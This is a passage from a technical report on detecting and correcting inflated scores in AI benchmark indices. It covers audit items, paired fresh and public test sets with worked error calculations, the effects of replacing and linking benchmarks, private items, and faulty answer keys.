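Auditors can test what a perturbation audit detects by leaking items on purpose. *CoreEval* (2025) simulated contamination in eight open models and compared the effects on original and updated data sets. It also distinguished between gains from seeing the test items and gains from understanding the task better. An audit should make this distinction too, because a model that has only learned the task may also lose points when the items change.

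### Audit items inside the regular test

*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes including audit items in the high-stakes test itself, so that the same pupils answer both kinds of item on the same occasion. Besides pupils' low motivation, it lists three drawbacks of separate audit tests: suitable ones are often unavailable, their scores are generally on a different scale from those of the high-stakes test, and schools may exclude different pupils from each test. Even NAEP covers only three grades and not every year.

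To decide which audit items to write, Koretz and Béguin treat a score as the result of many elements of performance. The test weight of element *i* is

*λᵢ = ∂(score) / ∂πᵢ*

where *πᵢ* is the pupil's performance on that element. Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance for the conclusion that people draw from the score. Inflation becomes possible when the two kinds of weight differ in a predictable way. On one state test, for example, coordinate geometry had far more weight than the official standards suggested, because many algebra items happened to use it.

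Content audit items cover material that matters for the conclusion but is missing from the regular items. Style audit items cover the usual material in an unfamiliar form. If a test always shows straight-line graphs with positive slopes, a style audit item could show one with a negative slope. The evaluator then compares performance on the regular and audit items. A larger drop from regular to audit items in some schools suggests inflation there, provided that the drop would otherwise be about the same across schools.

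New York's education department let researchers try such designs in a project that Koretz led from 2011 to 2016. IES, the federal research institute that funded the project, describes it in *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions*. In many of the first trials, which used mathematics tests in three grades, the audit items worked as expected. The gap between scores on regular and audit items was related to factors that earlier research had linked to test preparation, including school poverty and whether a pupil had just missed the "proficient" level the year before. A number of comparisons found no sign of inflation, but the trials were strongly biased against detecting it, so those results don't show that there was none.

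An AI index could use the same approach. An evaluator could add 20 new items to every 100 regular ones, run both sets with the same tools and effort settings, and publish both scores. For a coding benchmark, content audit items might use programming languages that the benchmark leaves out, and style audit items might describe a familiar kind of fault in a customer's words instead of a developer's. The evaluator would need a supply of new items, because testing most commercial models means sending the items to the developer's servers.

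### Evidence on whole indices

Neither Epoch AI nor Artificial Analysis appears to have published an audit that pairs every benchmark in its index with fresh items. The best available evidence concerns the gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI's index seems to understate. Epoch AI cautions about tuning by developers of open models, and in the earlier comparison of public and private benchmarks, open models were about four months further behind on the private ones.

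By Epoch AI's figures, a lag of four months has recently corresponded to roughly 8 index points. If inflation caused all of the extra four months' lag on private benchmarks, the real gap between open and closed models would be about 16 points instead of 8. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, an 8-point error would mean overestimating open models' time horizons, relative to closed ones, by a factor of about three (2^(8/5)). This is probably too high, because some of the extra lag may reflect a real weakness in reasoning, and the Epoch index already includes some benchmarks with private items. A better estimate would require public and private versions of the same tasks.

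Time horizons can also serve as a check on individual models. If a model has an index value of 160 but a time horizon typical of models at 155, its index value may be 5 points too high. But if METR's estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, that alone amounts to 5 index points each way. The check is therefore more useful for groups, such as all the open models released in one year. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a group that specialises in programming could look better on them than it is in general.

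Buyers can compare an index with performance in use. A law firm could have several models draft answers to 200 of its past cases and ask lawyers to grade them without knowing which model wrote which. If one developer's models repeatedly do worse than their index values predict, the firm has reason to discount those values. It wouldn't know whether the cause is inflation or a real weakness in law, but the difference hardly matters for this purchase.

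### A worked audit

Suppose an index averages five benchmarks with equal weights, and each benchmark has 200 public items and 200 matching fresh ones, for a total of 1,000 of each kind. Two developers, A and B, have each replaced an old model with a new one, and the evaluator runs all four models on every item. For simplicity, each model's results are the same on every benchmark.

| | Old model | New model | Wrong → right | Right → wrong | Gain (points) |
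|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, public items | 50% | 68% | 24% | 6% | 18 |
| A, fresh items | 46% | 56% | 18% | 8% | 10 |
| B, public items | 52% | 64% | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| B, fresh items | 49% | 59% | 19% | 9% | 10 |

The estimated inflation is the gain on public items minus the gain on fresh items, which is 8 points for A and 2 for B. A's new model leads B's on the public items, 68% to 64%, but trails it on the fresh items, 56% to 59%.

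To find the error, let *u* be the share of items that went from wrong to right, *v* the share that went from right to wrong, and *n* the number of items. The gain is *u* − *v*, and its standard error is

*SE = √([u + v − (u − v)²] / n)*

The standard error of A's gain is √(0.2676/1000), or 1.64 points, on the public items and 1.58 points on the fresh ones. The standard error of the difference between the two gains is √(1.64² + 1.58²) = 2.3 points. For B, it is also 2.3 points.

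| | Estimated inflation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3.5 to 12.5 |
| B | 2 | −2.5 to 6.5 |
| A minus B | 6 | −0.4 to 12.4 |

The audit gives good evidence that A's gain is inflated. Even with 1,000 fresh items, it can't establish whether B's is, and it narrowly fails to show that A's inflation is greater than B's. The last interval treats the errors for A and B as independent, but both developers' models answered the same items, so an item-by-item analysis might narrow it. To have an 80% chance of detecting 5 points of inflation in one model's gain, the evaluator would need about 1,600 items of each kind.

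Small benchmarks with a large weight cause much of the error. If one of the five had only 30 fresh items and kept its 20% weight, the standard error of A's gain on the fresh items would rise from 1.6 to 2.3 points. Real indices include benchmarks of this size, such as AIME25.

The estimate covers only inflation added between the old model and the new one. If A's old model already had 5 points of inflation on the public items and the new model kept them, those points cancel out. The old models' lower scores on the fresh items, 46% and 49%, could reflect such earlier inflation, but they could equally mean that the fresh items are slightly harder.

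### How an honest gain can look inflated

A slight difference in difficulty barely affects the result in this example. On the S-shaped curve, an ability gain that raises a score from 50% to 68% also raises one from 46% to 64%, so A should have gained about 18 points on the fresh items too. But a large difference can look like inflation. Suppose a model's real improvement raises its score on the public items from 38% to 62%. If the fresh items are so hard that the old model gets only 8% of them right, the same improvement raises that score to 19%. The gains are about 24 and 11 points, and subtracting one from the other would suggest about 13 points of inflation where there is none. The evaluator can avoid this by converting scores to positions on the curve before subtracting, or by comparing the model with reference models, as Dekoninck and colleagues do. SWE-bench Pro is harder than SWE-bench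 Verified by design, so a lower score on it doesn't by itself show that the Verified score was inflated.

Random noise makes some fresh scores too high and others too low, so it doesn't bias the average drop from public to fresh items, but it tends to exaggerate any drop chosen for being large. Suppose 50 models each take 200 public and 200 fresh items, and each model has a 60% chance of solving any item. The difference between a model's two scores has a standard error of 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 50 drops will be about 11 points, even though no score is inflated. The average drop, or the drop for a family of models chosen in advance, is therefore much safer to quote than the largest.

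Faulty items bias the average. New items have often been checked less than old ones, and if 10% of them have a wrong answer key, a real gain of 18 points shows up as about 16. Having people solve the new items before the audit would catch many of these errors and help match their difficulty to that of the old items.

Differences in content between the public test and the fresh test are the hardest to deal with. Suppose a model has really gained 20 points in algebra and 10 in geometry. A public test with equal shares of the two shows a gain of 15 points, and a fresh test with 20% algebra and 80% geometry shows 12. The three-point difference is inflation if the fresh test has the mix that people have in mind when they read the score, but not if the index is supposed to measure algebra and geometry equally. Publishing the gain for each topic lets readers weight the topics themselves.

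## What replacing, hiding and linking benchmarks can repair

An index maker who learns that a benchmark's scores are inflated can replace the benchmark, hide its items, or keep it and try to correct for the inflation. Artificial Analysis often replaces benchmarks, though not necessarily because of inflation. According to its published version history, none of the ten evaluations in version 4.0 of its index (January 2026) appears unchanged in version 5.0 (October 2026).

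| Version 4.0 | What happened in 2026 | Version 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Hard (44 tasks) | Replaced in June and again in September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks) |
| AA-Omniscience (6,000 questions) | Revised in October | AA-Omniscience v1.1 (3,000 questions) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2,158 questions) | Replaced in October by a refined version | HLE-Diamond (1,000 questions) |
| CritPt (70 problems) | Revised and shortened in October | CritPt v2, hard subset (40 problems) |
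| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | Replaced in June and again in September | AutomationBench-AA |
| GDPval-AA (professional tasks) | Revised twice, removed in October | – |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Grading changed in September, removed in October | – |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | Revised in September, removed in October | – |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Removed in September | – |
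| IFBench (following instructions) | Removed in June | – |
| – | Added in September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| – | Added in October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science |

Revised versions of Terminal-Bench, AA-Omniscience, Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt make up 45% of the new index by weight. The other 55% comes from benchmarks that weren't in version 4.0 in any form.

### The stated reasons

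Most of the stated reasons for removing or replacing benchmarks concern difficulty and realism. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three benchmarks that AI companies often cited in their marketing. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes this as a shift from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tests. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so high that it hardly separates them. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave saturation as its reason for removing IFBench, and described the replacements for Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom as harder and more realistic. The version history gives no reasons for later removals, such as that of GPQA Diamond.

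Both contamination and real progress can saturate a benchmark, so these decisions aren't evidence that the company suspected leaks. OpenAI, by contrast, named contamination as a reason when it dropped SWE-bench Verified. One of the changes does limit contamination, whatever the motive was, because Artificial Analysis removed from AA-Omniscience the 600 questions it had previously published. In the same revision, it filtered out saturated questions and corrected faulty ones.

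Removing saturated items can make the remaining inflation worse. The hard subset of CritPt leaves out 30 problems that seven leading models had solved in every attempt. Suppose two models solve 54 and 50 of the original 70 problems, including all 30 of these. They score 77% and 71% on the full set but 60% and 50% on the hard subset, so the gap grows from 6 points to 10. If the first model's four extra solutions come from leaked items, its unfair advantage grows by the same amount. Such a filter removes leaked problems that all seven models have memorised but keeps those that only one has memorised, which distort a ranking more.

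### What replacement does to the trend

A new set of benchmarks also breaks the time series. The table gives the leading model's score at several dates in 2026.

| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 51 |
| 7 June | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| October | 5.0 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
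| November | 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

In a plot of these numbers, the best models would appear to get worse twice, in June and in the autumn. The October score comes from Linford's *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (2026), and the 7 June score comes from MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), which copies the company's results. With that copy, we can compare the same models under versions 4.0 and 4.1.

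| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

Some of the differences may come from effort settings, which MEO Advisors doesn't list, but the changes are too unequal for a single correction to work. Claude Opus 4.8's lead over MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, almost doubled, from 6.7 points to 12. This could be because open models had more inflated scores on the old benchmarks, or because they were worse at long tasks with tools, since three evaluations of that kind made up half of version 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not open, fell about as far as MiniMax M3. Comparing scores across versions is therefore a poor substitute for an audit, because the construct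 changes along with the items.

Even a small update can affect close rankings. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade three of the evaluations and updated the tasks and grader of a fourth. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

### Linking the old scale to the new one

Linking can repair the series if some models have taken both versions. A common method matches the average and the spread of those models' scores:

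*old-scale score = m_old + (s_old / s_new) × (new score − m_new)*

Here *m* is the average and *s* the standard deviation of the common models' scores on each version. For the six models above, the average is 56.5 on the old version and 47.8 on version 4.1, and the ratio of the old standard deviation to the new one is 0.63. Claude Fable 5's score of 60 on version 4.1 converts to about 64 on the old scale. If we used only one common model and added back the points it lost between versions, the result would be 65 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 71 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so much of the apparent progress would depend on the choice of linking model.

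The other approach keeps one or more benchmarks in both versions and assumes that a given score on them always reflects the same ability. Suppose an index maker replaces all benchmarks except one, and models' scores on this common benchmark have always matched their index scores. Last year's best model scored 60 on the index. Three new models, P, Q and R, average 40 on the new benchmarks. If they average 64 on the common benchmark, the index maker adds 24 points to every new score to put it on the old scale. If leaked items raise that common-benchmark average to 70, the adjustment becomes 30 points.

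| Model | Score on new benchmarks | Old scale, no inflation (+24) | Old scale, inflated link (+30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 46 | 70 | 76 |
| Q | 40 | 64 | 70 |
| R | 34 | 58 | 64 |
| S (released later) | 50 | 74 | 80 |

Every linked score is 6 points too high, although nothing on the new benchmarks has leaked. Model S gets the extra points even though it never took the common benchmark. The ranking is correct, and so is the 4-point improvement from P to S, but P appears to be 16 points better than last year's best model when the real difference is 10. This false jump at the changeover stays in the trend for as long as people use the scale.

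If only P had seen the leaked items and scored 18 points too high on the common benchmark, the shift would be the same, and P's rivals would gain as much from the leak as P would.

Linking through several common benchmarks helps if their inflation is unrelated. With four of them, 6 points of inflation on one would shift the scale by 1.5 points. The index maker could also notice the problem, because the adjustment calculated from that benchmark would add 30 points, while the others would add about 24. But if all four had the same 6 points of inflation, each would give an adjustment of 30, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Further replacements can add to the error if inflation keeps growing on the benchmarks used for linking.

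Artificial Analysis still runs GPQA Diamond and IFBench on new models and reports the results separately, so others could use those results to link versions of the index. GPQA Diamond would be a risky choice because its questions are public, and the deliberate leak by Wang and colleagues raised a model's score on it by 17 points.

Running old models on the new benchmarks is safer. In the example, last year's best model would score 36 on them, 10 points below P, so the old scale would be unnecessary. This works only if the old model is still available and does not score close to zero. Index makers often do not score old models on new versions. Of the 110 model architectures in Raschka's (2026) gallery, 87 had a page at Artificial Analysis, but on 2 November only 15 had a total for version 5.0. Raschka shows each version's score separately and warns that differences between versions may reflect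 the evaluations as well as the models.

### Keeping old benchmarks and refitting

Epoch AI avoids the break by keeping old benchmarks and estimating all models and benchmarks together whenever it adds data. It includes older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. For some of these, the scores come from developers' own reports, and Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering ones. It tries to limit this bias by using its own tests and independent leaderboards.

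Linking benchmarks is better than replacing them for tracking progress over several years. However, it keeps exposed items in the chain of comparisons, so inflated scores on an old benchmark can still distort the values assigned to newer models.

Epoch AI can correct mistakes by refitting the index. If an audit finds that a benchmark leaked in 2025, Epoch AI can drop the later results on it, or treat it as a different benchmark from then on, and recalculate every value. With a fixed linking constant like the 30 points above, the error stays until somebody revises the whole published series. But refitting changes past values, so readers need dated copies of the index to tell a revision from real progress.

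### What private items protect

Evaluations that Artificial Analysis doesn't mark as public now make up 60% of its index by weight, which matches Linford's figure. One of them is AutomationBench-AA, which uses 657 held-out tasks from a benchmark by the software company Zapier. Models must complete office work in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. A developer that collects text from the web won't pick up these tasks by accident, so keeping them secret is a good defence against the most common kind of leak.

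It does little to stop developers from tuning models to the task type. Zapier has published the benchmark's code and a paper about it, so a developer can write thousands of similar tasks in the same simulated applications and train a model on them. The resulting gain may be partly real skill at office work and partly familiarity with the simulation.

Secrecy also doesn't prevent inflation from repeated scoring, which doesn't depend on anyone seeing an item. If a developer could have ten equally good variants scored and publish only the best result, it would gain up to 2.9 points on 657 pass-or-fail tasks at a true success rate of 60%. On 132 tasks, the number in FrontierCode, it would gain up to 6.6 points. The real gains would be smaller because AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit and FrontierCode averages three attempts per task. Only a limit on submissions or a new test for the chosen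 variant would remove them.

Private items also stop being fully private when evaluators use them. To test a commercial model, evaluators normally send the tasks to servers run by the developer or a cloud company. The developer may promise not to keep them, but outsiders can't easily check. Grading can expose the answers too. On AA-Omniscience, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each answer with the correct one, so whoever hosts that model also receives the answer key. There is no evidence that anybody has misused this access. AutomationBench-AA carries less risk, because ordinary programs check the final state of the simulated applications and no language model needs to see the solution.

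Items can also leak during the test if the model can search for the answer. Artificial Analysis therefore runs AA-Briefcase and CritPt without internet access. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects. A scanner flags attempts in which the model looks up the solution, and those attempts score zero.

### Secrecy and faulty items

The main drawback of secrecy is that fewer people can find mistakes. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) objects that proprietary evaluations limit access and depend on their owners' goodwill. Epoch AI compromises by letting people read every exchange with the model for most of the benchmarks it runs itself, behind a CAPTCHA that keeps out bots that collect training data. For FrontierMath, it shows only the exchanges on ten public questions. This protects the other problems but prevents outsiders from checking how the models' answers to them were graded.

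Outside scrutiny matters because faults are common even in popular benchmarks. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken in SWE-bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for the contaminated SWE-bench Verified. In a preprint from December, Yue and Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 MMLU questions and found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is at least 1.2% of the questions, enough to matter when models are a point apart. Stanford University (2025) also warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

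Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as an auditing initiative meant to provide consistent information on benchmark quality. The announcement links to reviews under three labels: verified, flawed and not enough information. These reviews could help index makers decide which benchmarks to include.

Checking items for errors doesn't show whether they have leaked, because models may have memorised an answer key whether or not it is correct. Errors in the key can occasionally help to detect contamination. A model that keeps giving the key's wrong answers has either seen the key or made the same mistakes as the question writers.

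### Which uses each remedy protects

No remedy protects all three main uses of an index by itself.

| Remedy | Ranking current models | Following progress | Predicting untested work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing benchmarks | Yes, until the new ones leak | No, breaks the series | Yes, if the new tasks are closer to real work |
| Linking through common benchmarks | No effect | Yes, if those benchmarks aren't inflated | No effect |
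| Running old models on new benchmarks | No effect | Yes, for models that are still available | No effect |
| Refitting all values | Partly, dilutes isolated leaks | Partly, keeps shared inflation | Little effect |
| Private items | Yes, against leaked answers | Yes, while the items stay secret | Little, tuning to the task type remains |
| Fresh items | Yes, against leaked answers | Yes, if old models take them too | Partly, if the format also changes |
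| Correcting faulty items | Yes | Yes, after regrading old results | Partly |
| Broader sampling | Yes, against isolated leaks | Partly | Yes |
| Robust aggregation | Yes, against isolated leaks | Little | No effect |
| Dropping suspect benchmarks | Yes, if the suspicion is right | Yes, if dropped for all dates | Partly, but narrows the index |
| Reporting an inflation range | Shows which gaps are too small to trust | Shows how uncertain the trend is | Limited |

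New items can distort a trend if their makers choose them by testing current models. Humanity's Last Exam selected its questions adversarially, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four other models. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing these six models with models not used in the selection, because the test may be biased against the six. A newer model could appear to have improved sharply only because the questions weren't selected to exploit its weaknesses.

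Broader sampling covers more topics and formats and draws tasks from a larger pool. If 100 tasks leak, they make up a sixth of a fixed test of 600 tasks. If the evaluator instead draws 600 tasks at random from a pool of 3,000, the same leak affects a thirtieth of the test on average. Narrow tuning also raises a broad index less, which makes broader sampling the most promising way to repair predictions about untested work. However, it is expensive, and the added benchmarks have to measure different things.

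Robust aggregation, such as the mean win rate, helps mainly when scores are inflated on only a few benchmarks. Dropping suspect benchmarks can change a trend considerably, as it did for Zhu's price estimates, so an index maker could drop whichever benchmarks produce an inconvenient result. A rule for dropping benchmarks that the index maker sets in advance and applies to every model would reduce this risk.

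### Reporting a range

When nobody knows how inflated a score is, the index maker can publish a range. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail, including leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. An index could combine such results using its own weights:

*lowest plausible score = I − Σ wⱼ × (highest plausible inflation on benchmark j)*

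Replacing "highest" with "lowest" gives the upper end. For example, the invented model from the table of index components scored 50.5. If audits found inflation of 0 to 10 points on FrontierCode, 0 to 8 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 2 to 12 on HLE-Diamond, with weights of 15%, 10% and 10%, these three would inflate the model's index score by 0.2 to 3.5 points. Its corrected score would be 47.0 to 50.3.

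This range assumes that the other 65% of the index is not inflated. If each of those components could be up to 10 points too high, the lower end falls by another 6.5 points, to 40.5. The range should account for the unaudited components, though this will often make it very wide. Auditing the benchmarks with the largest weights first is usually the quickest way to narrow it.

Comparisons between models can still be informative, because inflation that two models share cancels out. If auditors had good reason to think that two models' inflation differed by at most 2 points on every component, inflation could not fully explain a 3-point lead, even though each model's own range was almost 10 points wide.
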